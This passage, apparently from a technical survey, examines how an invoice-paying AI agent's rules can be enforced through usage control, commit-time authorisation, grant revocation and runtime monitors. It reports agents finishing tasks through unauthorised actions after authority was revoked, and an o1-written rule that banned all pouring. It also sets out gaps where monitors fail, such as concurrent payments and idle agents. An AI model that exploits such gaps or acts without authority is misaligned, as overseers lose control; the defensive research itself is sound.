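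The same penalties can make the daily limit optional. If other invoices use up the limit on each of the next three days, the fourth supplier has to wait four days. That delay adds 4 penalty points, while exceeding the limit today adds only 3, so the planner exceeds the limit. The penalties the company chose lead to this result, even though the company may never have decided that a four-day delay justifies breaking its limit.

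A hospital scheduler described by Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, has the same difficulty. One of its rules prohibits understaffing any shift, with a penalty of 5 points plus the number of missing nurses. Disregarding a nurse's stated preference adds 3 points. If the only choices were to leave a shift one nurse short, for 6 points, or to disregard three preferences, for 9, a scheduler that minimises the total would understaff the shift. Merhout and Inclezan made the penalty for understaffing higher because it threatens the hospital's operations, but several smaller penalties can still outweigh it. They use a separate hard constraint, which no plan may break, to ensure that no shift is empty.

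Tummala and Inclezan do something similar to protect people. They suggest a 50-point penalty for breaking the rules about pedestrians and school buses, and a constraint that excludes any plan incurring it. In emergency mode, only the constraint protects people, because the planner puts saving time before avoiding penalties. Without the constraint, it would accept any penalty, however large, to save a single unit of time.

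A penalty can also make it worthwhile to break a rule and repair the damage afterwards. Suppose a payment is due today, its acknowledgement hasn't arrived, and the bank needs three days to confirm whether it went through. If the agent waits and the payment turns out to have failed, it will be three days late, which carries a penalty of 3 points. If the penalty for paying twice is 2 points, the agent can limit its worst-case penalty by paying again at once and requesting a refund if necessary. R7 then becomes part of a plan to pay twice. The company can rule out that plan with a hard constraint against retrying an unconfirmed payment, but it still needs R7, because a fault in the payment service could duplicate a payment that the agent sent only once.

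## UCON: obligations and conditions during use

Because the finance officer can withdraw an approval while a payment is in the bank's queue, R6 needs checks that continue after the request.

UCON (usage control) treats access as a process that takes time. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, designed it for cases such as pay-per-use e-books and patient records, where a provider wants to keep control after access has begun. It adds two properties to older access control. Continuity means the system can keep checking during a use and can end it. Mutability means a use can change the facts that later decisions depend on, as when opening an e-book reduces the reader's credit.

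### Authorisations, obligations and conditions

A UCON decision concerns a subject, an object and a right, such as the invoice agent, invoice 1187 and the right to pay. Subjects and objects have attributes. The agent could have a running total of the day's payments, and the invoice could have an amount and an approval. A decision can rest on three grounds:

- An authorisation (A) tests attributes of the subject and the object, for instance whether a reader has enough credit for a book.
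- An obligation (B) tests whether somebody has performed a particular action, for instance accepting a licence.
- A condition (C) tests the environment, for instance the time of day or the load on the system.

This sense of "condition" is narrow. The officer's approval is an attribute of the invoice and the daily total is an attribute of the agent, so both halves of R6 are authorisations. Park and Sandhu admit that the boundaries are "somewhat fuzzy" and encode one hospital rule in all three ways. The rule lets a junior doctor operate only if a senior doctor is present. The system can compare the senior doctors' duty hours with the clock (a condition), require a senior doctor to agree to be there (an obligation), or look for a senior doctor in an attribute that lists who is on duty (an authorisation).

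The system can test each ground before the use ("pre") or during it ("on"). A digit shows when the system updates attributes. These choices give 16 core models:

| Decision | 0: no update | 1: update before use | 2: update during use | 3: update after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preA, preB | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| onA, onB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| preC, onC | Yes | No | No | No |

If the system makes its only decision before the use, an update during the use can affect only later requests, so it can wait until the use ends. Conditions never update attributes, because the subject doesn't control the environment.

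Most traditional access control belongs to preA0, with one decision and no updates. Selling access to an e-book for prepaid credit is preA1, because the system deducts the price before the reader opens the book. In another example, up to ten people can use an object at once. When an eleventh arrives, the system admits them and ends the use that started first. This is onA13, because it requires ongoing authorisation and updates to the list of users before and after each use.

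### Obligations before and during use

The formal definition of a pre-obligation has four parts:

```
preOBL ⊆ OBS × OBO × OB
getPreOBL(s, o, r) ⊆ preOBL
preB(s, o, r)  =  preFulfilled(x) for every x in getPreOBL(s, o, r)
allowed(s, o, r)  ⇒  preB(s, o, r)
```

Each element of preOBL specifies who must act (OBS), what they must act on (OBO), and what action they must take (OB). The function getPreOBL selects the elements that apply to a given subject, object and right. The system may allow the use only if all of these obligations have been fulfilled. If none apply, preB is true.

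An obligation can require action from someone other than the subject. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, a doctor may operate only if the patient has agreed to a consent form. The obligation is (patient, consent form, agree), and a patient who refuses does nothing wrong.

An ongoing obligation adds a time T, such as "always" or "every 30 minutes":

```
onOBL ⊆ OBS × OBO × OB × T
getOnOBL(s, o, r) ⊆ onOBL
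onB(s, o, r)  =  onFulfilled(x) for every x in getOnOBL(s, o, r)
allowed(s, o, r)  ⇒  true
stopped(s, o, r)  ⇐  ¬onB(s, o, r)
```

The line with `allowed` imposes no requirement at the start. The last line ends the use as soon as an obligation fails. For example, a free internet service could disconnect any user who closes a required advertisement.

### The states of a use

Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues (2005), in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, rewrote UCON in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. A single use moves through these states:

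```
initial ──tryaccess──▶ requesting ──permitaccess──▶ accessing ──endaccess──▶ end
                           │                            │
                       denyaccess                  revokeaccess
                           ▼                            ▼
                        denied                       revoked
```

The subject performs `tryaccess` and `endaccess`, and the system performs the other three actions. The system also updates attributes before, during or after the use.

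R6 becomes three rules, in which a is the agent and i is an invoice. The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier moment since the request", □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "at some later moment". A prime marks an attribute's value after an update.

```
(1) permitaccess(a, i, pay) →
        ◆( tryaccess(a, i, pay) ∧ i.approved
             ∧ a.total + i.amount ≤ 20000 )
        ∧ ◆preupdate(a.total)
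    preupdate:   a.total′ = a.total + i.amount

(2) □( ¬i.approved ∧ state(a, i, pay) = accessing
         → revokeaccess(a, i, pay) )

(3) revokeaccess(a, i, pay) → ◇postupdate(a.total)
    postupdate:  a.total′ = a.total − i.amount
```

Rule (1) checks the approval and the limit, then adds the invoice amount to the total. Rule (2) revokes a payment in progress if its approval disappears, and rule (3) then subtracts the amount from the total.

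### One day of payments

Suppose the officer has approved invoices for 9,000, 8,000 and 4,000 euros. A use begins when the system permits a payment and ends when the bank settles it.

| Time | Event | Check | Total afterwards | State of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent requests 9,000 | 0 + 9,000 = 9,000: passes | 9,000 | Accessing |
| 10:00 | The bank settles the 9,000 | None | 9,000 | End |
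| 11:00 | The agent requests 8,000 | 9,000 + 8,000 = 17,000: passes | 17,000 | Accessing |
| 11:30 | The agent requests 4,000 | 17,000 + 4,000 = 21,000: fails | 17,000 | Denied |
| 12:00 | The officer withdraws approval of the 8,000 | Approval: fails | 9,000 | Revoked |
| 12:15 | The agent requests 4,000 again | 9,000 + 4,000 = 13,000: passes | 13,000 | Accessing |

The request for 4,000 euros fails at 11:30 and succeeds at 12:15 because the total fell when the system revoked the other payment. The policy and the invoice didn't change. The rules don't reset the total at midnight. In UCON an attribute changes either through use or through an administrator, so the company would have to schedule the reset as an administrative action.

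The company could also treat the agent's whole working day as one use of the payment system. The system would update the total during that use and revoke access once the total reached 20,000 euros. If the officer withdrew no approvals, the agent would still have access after paying 9,000 and 8,000 euros, a total of 17,000. It would then pay another 4,000 and lose access at 21,000. This is closer to the wording of R6, under which the agent must stop when payments "reach" the limit. But it lets the agent exceed the limit by 1,000 euros, so the company has to decide which policy it meant.

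### Two payments at once

Suppose that, after the 9,000-euro payment, two copies of the agent request 8,000 and 4,000 euros at the same moment. They share one total. Rule (1) requires the check to pass at the time of the request and the update to come before the permission, but other events can happen in between:

| Step | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system checks the 8,000: 17,000 is within the limit | 9,000 |
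| 2 | The system checks the 4,000: 13,000 is within the limit | 9,000 |
| 3 | The system adds the 8,000 | 17,000 |
| 4 | The system adds the 4,000 | 21,000 |
| 5 | The system permits both payments | 21,000 |

Each payment satisfies rule (1), but together they exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues restrict their policies to a single use and leave interactions between simultaneous uses to future work.

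They also assume that every update happens instantly. In a real system, both updates might read the old total of 9,000 before either writes a new one. If the smaller payment's update is written last, the stored total is 13,000 euros, although the agent has paid 21,000. The system would then permit another 7,000, bringing the real total to 28,000.

An ongoing check on the total could detect the excess while both payments are still in the queue. But the check would fail for both, so the system would revoke both unless the policy also specified which to keep, as in the ten-user example. AGAC, whose closest ancestor is UCON according to Wei and Xiong, avoids this problem with its shared ledger.

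The system must also decide when to release reserved money. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. If the bank had accepted the 8,000-euro payment before noon, rule (3) would free money that the company had already spent. The system should therefore keep the amount reserved until the bank confirms the cancellation. Retries have a related problem, because an agent that gets no reply may split the payment or switch to another tool, and the new request may then lack the identifier that would mark it as a repeat.

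### An obligation as the price of access

A UCON obligation is an action required for a use to be allowed or to continue. Someone who won't accept a licence doesn't get the document, but has broken no rule. The same applies to an ongoing obligation. If a user must keep an advertisement open to stay connected, closing it only ends the connection.

In the temporal-logic version of UCON, an idle agent provably complies with every policy. Zhang and colleagues show that eight rule schemes, all conditionals, are enough to write any policy in the model. Three apply when the system permits a use, three while a use is in progress, one when the subject ends it, and one when the system revokes it. If the agent never performs `tryaccess`, every use stays in its initial state and none of these events occurs. Every rule is then true because its "if" part is false.

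UCON therefore can't express R3, the requirement to pay each approved invoice within 30 days. It can express what the agent must do before and during a payment, but not that the agent must make the payment. Adding obligations doesn't help, because if the company made reporting to the treasurer a pre-obligation of every payment, an agent that neither reported nor paid would still comply.

Park and Sandhu distinguish obligations from duties, which an organisation assigns "regardless of the subjects' requests", and exclude duties from the model to avoid unnecessary complexity. R3 is a duty in this sense. Even a model that included it would need a separate mechanism to make the agent act, because only the subject can perform `tryaccess`.

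The rules give only necessary conditions for permission, so a system that refused every request would satisfy them. Park and Sandhu chose this form so that other policies could add further restrictions.

### Obligations that fall due after use

R4 requires the agent to notify the treasurer within an hour *after* a large payment. Park and Sandhu call such cases "global obligations". In their example, a member of a music service pays a monthly bill for songs already played. The bill can affect future requests but not the use it charges for, so they place such obligations outside the core models.

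Zhang and colleagues call these post-obligations and leave them to a future administrative model. If a subject fails to fulfil one, an administrator must take compensatory action. They also report that in 2002 Bettini and colleagues called actions before access "provisions" and actions afterwards "obligations". In those terms, UCON's pre-obligations are provisions, and R4 is an obligation that UCON lacks.

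An ongoing obligation can cover part of R4. If a payment is still in the bank's queue after an hour without a notification, the system can revoke it. If the bank settles the payment after ten minutes, the use is over and the system can no longer revoke it.

*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) covers obligations with time limits in GUCON, a later usage-control framework. It attaches temporal properties to obligations and formally defines the states an obligation can be in. This approach suits R4 better than a test that permits or stops a use, because the duty to notify the treasurer can remain open after the payment ends.

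According to the same work, UCON still has no standard policy language or implementation. UCON+, a later version with broader monitoring, administration and delegation, is also hard to specify. *Specifying a Usage Control System* (Schöpp, Xu and colleagues, 2023) identifies continuous control, obligations and concurrency as the difficult parts. According to the paper, the XACML standard describes policy behaviour well enough for ordinary attribute-based access control, but the intended behaviour is much harder to define when attributes change during use. The paper specifies UCON+ and implements the specification in Answer Set Programming, the form of logic programming that AOPL also uses.

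### Authority tied to current evidence

The grounds for trusting an AI agent can also change while it works. A company may replace the agent's language model, or the agent may meet circumstances that nobody tested. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) extends continuous authorisation to such cases with a design called ACCA.

ACCA separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains a valid record after a crash, but it no longer applies to the market the agent is trading in. ACCA determines which claims about the agent the applicable evidence supports, and a policy turns those claims into limits. The limits cannot exceed a ceiling the principal set in advance. Whenever the limits change, ACCA increases a version number called the epoch. Each authorised action carries the epoch in which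 it was authorised, and the enforcement point rejects the action if that epoch is out of date.

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading project with a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was 30,000 dollars per order, and in a normal market the policy let the agent place live orders of up to 10,000. When the market entered an untested state, ACCA cut the limit to 1,000 dollars and withdrew permission for live trading. The agent could then only propose simulated orders, which needed human approval. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal.

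In another test, the agent presented an order authorised before such a change. The gateway rejected it without contacting the broker. A more tolerant policy, given the same evidence, allowed live trading to continue with a limit of 5,000 dollars. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.

The prototype's 48 trading tests cover these and related cases. Recalculating an agent's authority took about 3.6 microseconds on a laptop processor, although Shajari measured this in a security-operations configuration and excluded network delays. The tests are good evidence that the prototype follows its rules, but they don't measure whether lower limits prevent losses. ACCA responds only to declared dependencies, and the gateway can't recall an order if authority changes just after the check.

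### Checks at the moment an action takes effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses that remaining gap with commit-time authorisation, which moves the final check into the operation that makes a change permanent. For R6, the payment service would check the officer's approval and accept the payment in one indivisible step.

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, an approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten.

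Commit-time authorisation requires one complete justification for the exact action. It must contain a live approval, up-to-date facts, completed preliminary steps, a match between the approved and the requested action, and a permitted route for carrying it out. Checking these parts separately isn't enough. Suppose the officer approves an invoice for 6,000 euros and the supplier corrects it to 7,000. The officer approves the new version, then withdraws that second approval but forgets the first. One approval is live and the other matches the current invoice. A system that looks for each property separately finds both, although no live approval covers 7,000 euros. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

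```
sufficient:    ∃ justification  ∀ part   the part is valid
insufficient:  ∀ part  ∃ justification   the part is valid
```

Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called CommitGate on this principle and proved its main properties in the proof-checking language Lean. In one experiment, five language models worked on 18 service tasks in which somebody's authority or data could change along the way, with instructions that stated the authorisation rule. When the agents were told of a change in time, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly finished their tasks through unauthorised actions, even when they could have looked up the change.

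In a second experiment, agents fixed software bugs and published the results. Before they published, an owner revoked permission for the production system. A service that checked only the software version accepted all 12 revoked changes, while a service with commit-time checks accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published instead to a separate test system, which their instructions named as a fallback. So an agent can continue its work after a refusal if the principal has authorised an alternative.

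CommitGate also refused 28 unauthorised writes in approval workflows built with LangChain, a common toolkit for agents. In those workflows, the model had no turn between the revocation and the write, so even a perfectly obedient model couldn't have stopped the write. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to each decision compared with a simpler direct check. Its guarantee covers only services that perform the final check and facts that the policy mentions.

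### Revoking work that an agent has handed on

Suppose the invoice agent delegates a payment to a sub-agent, which places it in a queue. Even if the company then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees its process exit, the queued payment can still go through. Shutting down the sub-agent might stop the payment, but it could also interrupt any work the sub-agent is doing for another department under separate authority.

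*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for this case. A central ledger first retires the grant, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Each service then sets up a "fence", a check that rejects later actions under the retired grant. The services also account for actions they accepted before setting up their fences, and for messages still travelling between them. A shared sub-agent may continue only if it switches to authority that doesn't depend on the retired grant.

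The protocol reports "quiescent" if no further protected action can occur under the old grant, "not quiescent" if some work remains live, and "indeterminate" if the evidence is incomplete. It never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 scenarios without real outside services, and every outcome matched their prediction. Cancelling the task didn't stop an already scheduled action in either of the two scenarios that relied on cancellation alone. Retiring the grant without fences didn't stop it either. With fences, the services rejected the late action, even after a restart. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 records and rejected 44 deliberately faulty ones. These tests support the logic of the protocol, but they don't show how many commercial services could take part.

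The protocol can't reverse a payment that the bank accepted before the fence was in place. It also needs the bank's cooperation. If the bank offers no fence, no expiry time and no reliable way to find out what happened to a payment, the result stays "indeterminate", and the money may still leave the company's account.

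## Which obligations a monitor can enforce

Fences and commit-time checks stop payments that should not go through. They don't help when an agent never pays an approved invoice (R3) or never tells the treasurer about a large payment (R4), because the agent breaches these obligations by failing to act. A monitor's options then depend on whether it can only stop the agent or can also act itself.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

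Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. A monitor can't enforce any more policies if it refuses the step and tells the program instead of terminating it. Schneider's analysis therefore also covers an enforcement point that blocks a tool call and lets the agent try something else.

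An execution is the sequence of steps a program takes, which may be endless. If such a monitor can enforce a policy, there is a test, ok, that meets three conditions:

```
(1)  the program complies  ⟺  ok(σ) for every possible execution σ
(2)  ¬ok(τ)  →  ¬ok(τσ)    for every continuation σ of a finite τ
(3)  ¬ok(σ)  →  ¬ok(τ)     for some finite beginning τ of σ
```

Condition (1) holds because the monitor watches a single execution and can't compare it with others. This excludes rules about information flow, since whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other executions. Condition (2) holds because the program may halt at any step, so the monitor can't allow a τ that breaks the policy even if a later step would repair it. Condition (3) holds because a monitor that intervenes must do so after finitely many steps.

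A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which means that any execution that violates it does so after a finite number of steps, and no later steps can undo the violation.

Suppose R3 had no deadline, and the agent only had to pay each approved invoice eventually. The finance officer approves invoice 1187 and the agent does nothing. If the record so far counts as a violation, a later payment would repair it, which contradicts condition (2). If it doesn't, then a longer record of waiting doesn't either, however long the agent has waited. Only waiting forever breaks the rule, which contradicts condition (3). "Pay eventually" is therefore not a safety property, and a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce it.

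Schneider gives the example of a merchant who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the merchant from doing anything except deliver the service, but the merchant can still do nothing. The monitor could enforce a stricter policy that implies the desired one, but that policy may be useless. For example, blocking every approval would ensure that no approved invoice goes unpaid, but it would also prevent suppliers from being paid.

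### Deadlines and the clock

Like R3, R4 is a safety property because it has a deadline. If the agent pays 4,800 euros at 10:15 and the treasurer has heard nothing by 11:15, no later message can undo the breach. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce either requirement, because even if it terminates the agent at 11:14, the deadline still passes a minute later.

Schneider found the same difficulty in a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because time keeps passing even after it stops the program. It can enforce the rule if the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds. If the agent had to notify the treasurer within ten actions of a payment, the monitor could let nine other actions through and then refuse everything except the notification. An agent that stopped working at that point would comply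 with the rule, even though it hadn't notified the treasurer.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), build the clock into the theory. They divide actions into those a monitor controls and those it only observes. To control an action here means to be able to prevent it, not to be able to bring it about. A tick of the clock is only observable. With one tick per minute, R4 leads to these two sequences:

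```
pay, 60 ticks    complies: the agent can still notify the treasurer
pay, 61 ticks    violates R4, but the monitor can't prevent a tick
```

The monitor has to allow the first sequence, because Basin and colleagues also require that it never stop an execution that complies. It could only have prevented the payment, and doing that would also block payments by agents that were about to send the notification on time.

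Basin and colleagues therefore tighten the definition of safety. Every violation must already be beyond repair after some sequence that doesn't end with an only-observable action. R4 fails this test because after the payment a notification can still satisfy the rule, but without one, ticks alone lead to a breach. One of their own examples, a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, passes because the monitor can refuse the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or the ticks.

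The second half of R6 has the same form as the login rule. The monitor can only observe the officer withdrawing an approval, but the agent's next payment request is controllable, so the monitor can refuse it. For a payment already in the bank's queue, enforcement depends on whether the company can still revoke it.

Basin and colleagues prove that if a finite-state machine can recognise the sequences that comply with a policy, a program can decide whether the policy is enforceable. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so the check may be slow for large policies. For policies in the wider class of context-free languages, no program can decide enforceability in every case.

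### Monitors that insert and hold back actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give the monitor more power. Their edit automaton receives each action the program attempts and can insert an action of its own, or suppress the program's action so that nobody outside sees it.

Suppression lets the monitor hold actions back until the sequence as a whole is acceptable. When the agent asks to pay 4,800 euros, the monitor reports success but holds the payment. When the agent notifies the treasurer, the monitor releases the payment and the notification together. If the agent never sends the notification, the monitor never releases the payment, so no payment goes unreported.

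With this method an edit automaton can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, provided that a program can test each finite sequence and that doing nothing complies:

```
an endless execution complies  ⟺  infinitely many of its
                                  finite beginnings comply
```

Every safety property meets this definition, and so do some rules that are not safety properties. An example is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. "Report every payment eventually" meets it only if the agent handles one payment at a time. Suppose the agent always makes the next payment before reporting the last:

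pay 1, pay 2, notify 1, pay 3, notify 2, pay 4, notify 3, …

The agent reports every payment in the end, but after the first payment there is always at least one it hasn't reported yet. The monitor would wait forever for all of them to be reported and release nothing. It could release each payment together with its notification, but this would reorder the agent's actions, and the strict form of enforcement that Ligatti and colleagues analyse doesn't allow that.

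The monitor can't delay every action this way. If an agent needs a reply to an email before it can continue, the monitor can't hold the email and report it as sent. A payment raises the same problem if the agent's next step depends on the bank's confirmation. Holding payments back can also make the agent miss the deadline in R3.

For R4, insertion is the better method. As with an XACML obligation, the monitor can send the treasurer a fixed notice itself, using the supplier, amount and time from the payment record. Enforcement is then about as reliable as the messaging service. If the treasurer also wanted to know why the agent considered the payment justified, a fixed notice wouldn't be enough.

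The monitor could also insert a payment to meet R3. It would need a timer, because an edit automaton reacts to the program's actions and an idle agent takes none. It would also need access to the payment system. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't insert an action without the necessary secret keys. With both the timer and the access, it could pay every approved invoice on the thirtieth day.

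But the agent may have left an invoice unpaid because it looked like a duplicate or because the supplier's bank details had just changed. A monitor that paid it automatically would override that judgement, and one that examined the invoice first would be doing the agent's job. Insertion works when the record determines what the required act is, which it doesn't when an invoice needs checking.

### Observable substitutes and penalties

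If a monitor can neither prevent a breach nor supply the missing act, the company can still arrange to find out about it and respond. Sometimes even the finding out takes preparation. Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, in *On Obligations* (2005), describe a government agency, A, that gives another agency, B, a citizen's data on condition that B deletes it within 90 days. A can't see B's database, so it replaces this obligation with three requirements that it can enforce:

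1. Before receiving the data, B agrees to an audit and to a penalty if the audit finds a breach.
2. After 90 days, A decides whether to investigate and, if so, asks an auditor to check.
3. If the auditor reports a breach, A applies the penalty.

The agreement is a precondition of access, and the other two requirements concern A's own actions. Unless A investigates every breach, together they don't guarantee that B pays a penalty for keeping the data. If A audits at random to save money, B may keep the data and escape the penalty. Hilty and colleagues call such losses the cost of observability. Instead of reserving the right to an audit, A could require B to deliver evidence regularly, or supply the data inside software that restricts its use. Such software doesn't prevent someone from copying whatever appears on the screen.

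*Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) turns this into a general procedure. The data provider first separates the obligations it can control from the rest. Among the rest, it finds those it can observe and, where possible, weakens the others until it can observe them too. It then attaches a method of observation and a compensating action to each. Anyone who breaks the weaker version of an obligation must also have broken the original, so that nobody is penalized for a breach that didn't happen. But someone can meet the weaker version and still break the original. For example, a log can show that B ran the command to delete the data even if a copy survives elsewhere. Pretschner and colleagues compare the method to cameras at traffic lights, which don't stop drivers from going through a red light but allow the police to fine them.

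The company doesn't need to weaken R3 and R4 if all payments and messages pass through systems it monitors. It only has to choose the compensating action. For example, AgenticRei's obligation manager raises an alert when a deadline passes.

A rule can also include the response to a missed deadline. *The Specification and Compilation of Obligation Policies for Program Monitoring* (Xu and Fong, 2012) contrasts "return book eventually", which a monitor may be unable to enforce, with a rule that the borrower returns the book within three weeks or owes a dollar a day. The company could reword R4 similarly: the agent must either notify the treasurer within an hour or make no further payments until it does. The agent could then break the rule only by making a payment, which the monitor can block, so the monitor can enforce the whole rule. This is the Cedar precondition with an hour's grace, and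 it has the same gap, since the agent could make its last payment and never notify the treasurer.

Xu and Fong designed a language for such rules and a tool that turns suitable ones into monitors. A typical rule names a trigger, an obligation, a deadline, and what the monitored program may do after meeting or missing the deadline. They measure the deadline in the program's actions, so an idle agent would never reach it unless clock ticks also counted as actions.

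A fine gives a borrower a reason to return the book. It is uncertain whether the prospect of losing access to the payment system would influence a language model in the same way.

### Whether the agent could have complied

Before blaming an agent for missing an obligation, the company should know whether the agent could have met it. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough, in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* (2006), accept that a system can't force its users to act, since any action it could carry out by itself would be the system's, not the user's. They propose that a system should instead be *accountable*, meaning that everyone will have the permissions they need to meet their obligations, as long as everyone else meets theirs. Whoever first misses an obligation is then responsible for the failure.

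They give every obligation a time window, because without a deadline nobody can say when a breach has occurred. The obligation to pay invoice 1187, approved on day 0, looks like this:

```
obl(invoice-agent, pay, invoice-1187, [day 0, day 30])
```

In a strongly accountable system, the agent can pay at any moment in the window. In a weakly accountable one, it only has to be able to pay at the end. Suppose the company suspends the agent's permission to pay while it closes its annual accounts. An administrator is obliged to withdraw the permission and later to restore it, and each of these obligations has a window of its own:

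| Administrator's obligations | Can the agent pay on day 24? | Can it pay on day 30? | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Withdraw on days 20–22, restore on days 26–28 | No | Yes | Weak |
| Withdraw on days 20–22, restore on days 29–31 | No | Not if the administrator waits until day 31 | None |

In the last case, the administrator can restore the permission on day 31, as instructed, and the agent will have missed its deadline though no one is at fault.

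The monitor can detect this on day 0. The officer's approval creates the obligation to pay, so the monitor runs the check before it accepts the approval, and the company can then bring the restoration forward. If the administrator later asks to withdraw the permission without having been obliged to, the monitor can check that request too, and either refuse it or allow it and then change the agent's deadline or release the agent from the obligation. The check also catches simpler mistakes, such as when AgenticRei's payments agent had to file a report but had no permission to do so.

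Weak accountability is enough only for an agent that tries again after a refusal. An agent that tries to pay on day 24, is refused and marks the task as impossible will miss the deadline, although it could have paid on day 30. Irwin and colleagues mention an even weaker version, which requires only that the action be possible at *some* moment in the window. They think it may suit automated agents that keep checking.

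In an arbitrary system, no program can always determine whether a state is accountable. Irwin and colleagues prove that the check is fast if obligations never create further obligations, the order of actions doesn't matter, and nobody loses the ability to do something. With n pending obligations and m policy rules, the check takes on the order of n × m steps for weak accountability and n² × m for strong. Dropping any one of the three conditions makes the general problem intractable. The year-end example violates the last condition, but Irwin and colleagues also give a method for systems in which actions simply grant or revoke individual permissions.

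R6 breaks the condition because every payment uses up part of the daily limit. Suppose four approved invoices for 6,500 euros each have the same deadline. The agent may leave all four to the last day, and once it has paid three, it can no longer pay the fourth, so the state is not even weakly accountable. The company can learn this when the officer approves the fourth invoice, while there is still time to spread the payments over several days.

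### What recent agent monitors can require

Some recent work on AI agents uses the word "obligation" for what is really a precondition. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five obligations in temporal logic, covering destructive actions, the removal of protections, financial transactions, exports of data and changes to devices. Each requires an approval, consent or confirmation earlier in the record. The first is:

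```
□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a) )
```

An agent that does nothing satisfies all five. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), is also backward-looking, because its rules can refer to a tool's output only if that output comes from a past step.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a rule language, also called AgentSpec, that can do more than block. A rule names an event, the facts to check when it occurs, and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model examine its own plan and correct it. R4 and part of R3 could look like this:

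```
rule @tell_treasurer
trigger state_change
check   large_payment_unreported
enforce invoke_action(send_notice, treasurer)
end

rule @pay_before_finishing
trigger agent_finish
check   approved_invoice_unpaid
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The first rule inserts a fixed notice, as an edit automaton could. The second applies when the agent tries to end its task while an approved invoice is unpaid. AgentSpec notifies the model of the violation, and the model plans a corrective action. Because the model still chooses whether to pay the invoice, the rule prompts payment but does not guarantee it.

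AgentSpec intervenes before the agent acts, after it gets the result, and when it finishes. If nobody starts the agent in December, none of these points occurs. To cover R3 fully, the company would also need a scheduler that starts the agent while invoices are waiting.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. With hand-written rules, the car complied in all eight traffic scenarios. In one, it had originally become stuck behind a stationary vehicle, so to succeed it had to overtake and finish the journey, which blocking alone could not have achieved. With the robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took under three milliseconds on average.

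Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less effective, achieving compliance in five of the eight traffic scenarios. One of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, even to water a plant. None of these tests included an obligation with a deadline of hours or days.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start from written policies. Their system uses a language model to extract rules from company handbooks and regulations and to translate them into temporal logic. The logic has operators for "eventually" and "until", so it can express a duty to act. However, ShieldAgent groups its rules by action and retrieves a group only when the agent proposes that action. It then compares how well the situation fits the rules with the action and without it:

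```
P(action taken) − P(action not taken)  ≥  ε
```

P is a probability that rises with the number and weight of the rules satisfied, and ε is a threshold the user sets. If a rule required the action, the comparison would favour it, but ShieldAgent makes the comparison only after the agent has proposed the action, so it never examines an action the agent has forgotten. Chen and colleagues' example rules from GitLab's handbook are all prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting confidential data without authorisation.

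On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, ShieldAgent classified about 91% of cases correctly and raised false alarms in 4.8%. It identified 90.1% of the rules the agents had broken. In another test, ShieldAgent gave a web agent feedback at each step. Among the tasks the agent completed, the share that complied with policy rose in all six web environments, for example from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site. These figures leave out unfinished tasks, so they can't show whether the agent completed fewer tasks with this feedback.

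Strict checks can prevent an agent from finishing its task. *LoopSkill* (2026) tested a workflow that required coding agents to supply exact identifiers, file paths and reports at every stage. Each check was reasonable by itself, but the chance of passing all of them was low, and no run reached the final stage within the 1,800-second limit. The workflow did make it easier to see where each run had stopped.

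## Purpose labels on data and on requests

R5 lets the agent use suppliers' bank details only to pay suppliers, but a request for the details looks the same whatever the agent will use them for. Purpose-based access control is meant to solve this with labels. A label on the data lists the permitted purposes, a label on the request gives the purpose of the access, and the system compares the two.

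*Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) presents this model for companies that hold customers' data. In its privacy policy, a company typically promises to use the data for billing or customer service, without naming the employees who may read it. Ordinary access control rules specify which people may take which actions, but not for what purposes.

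### The purpose tree and the compliance rule

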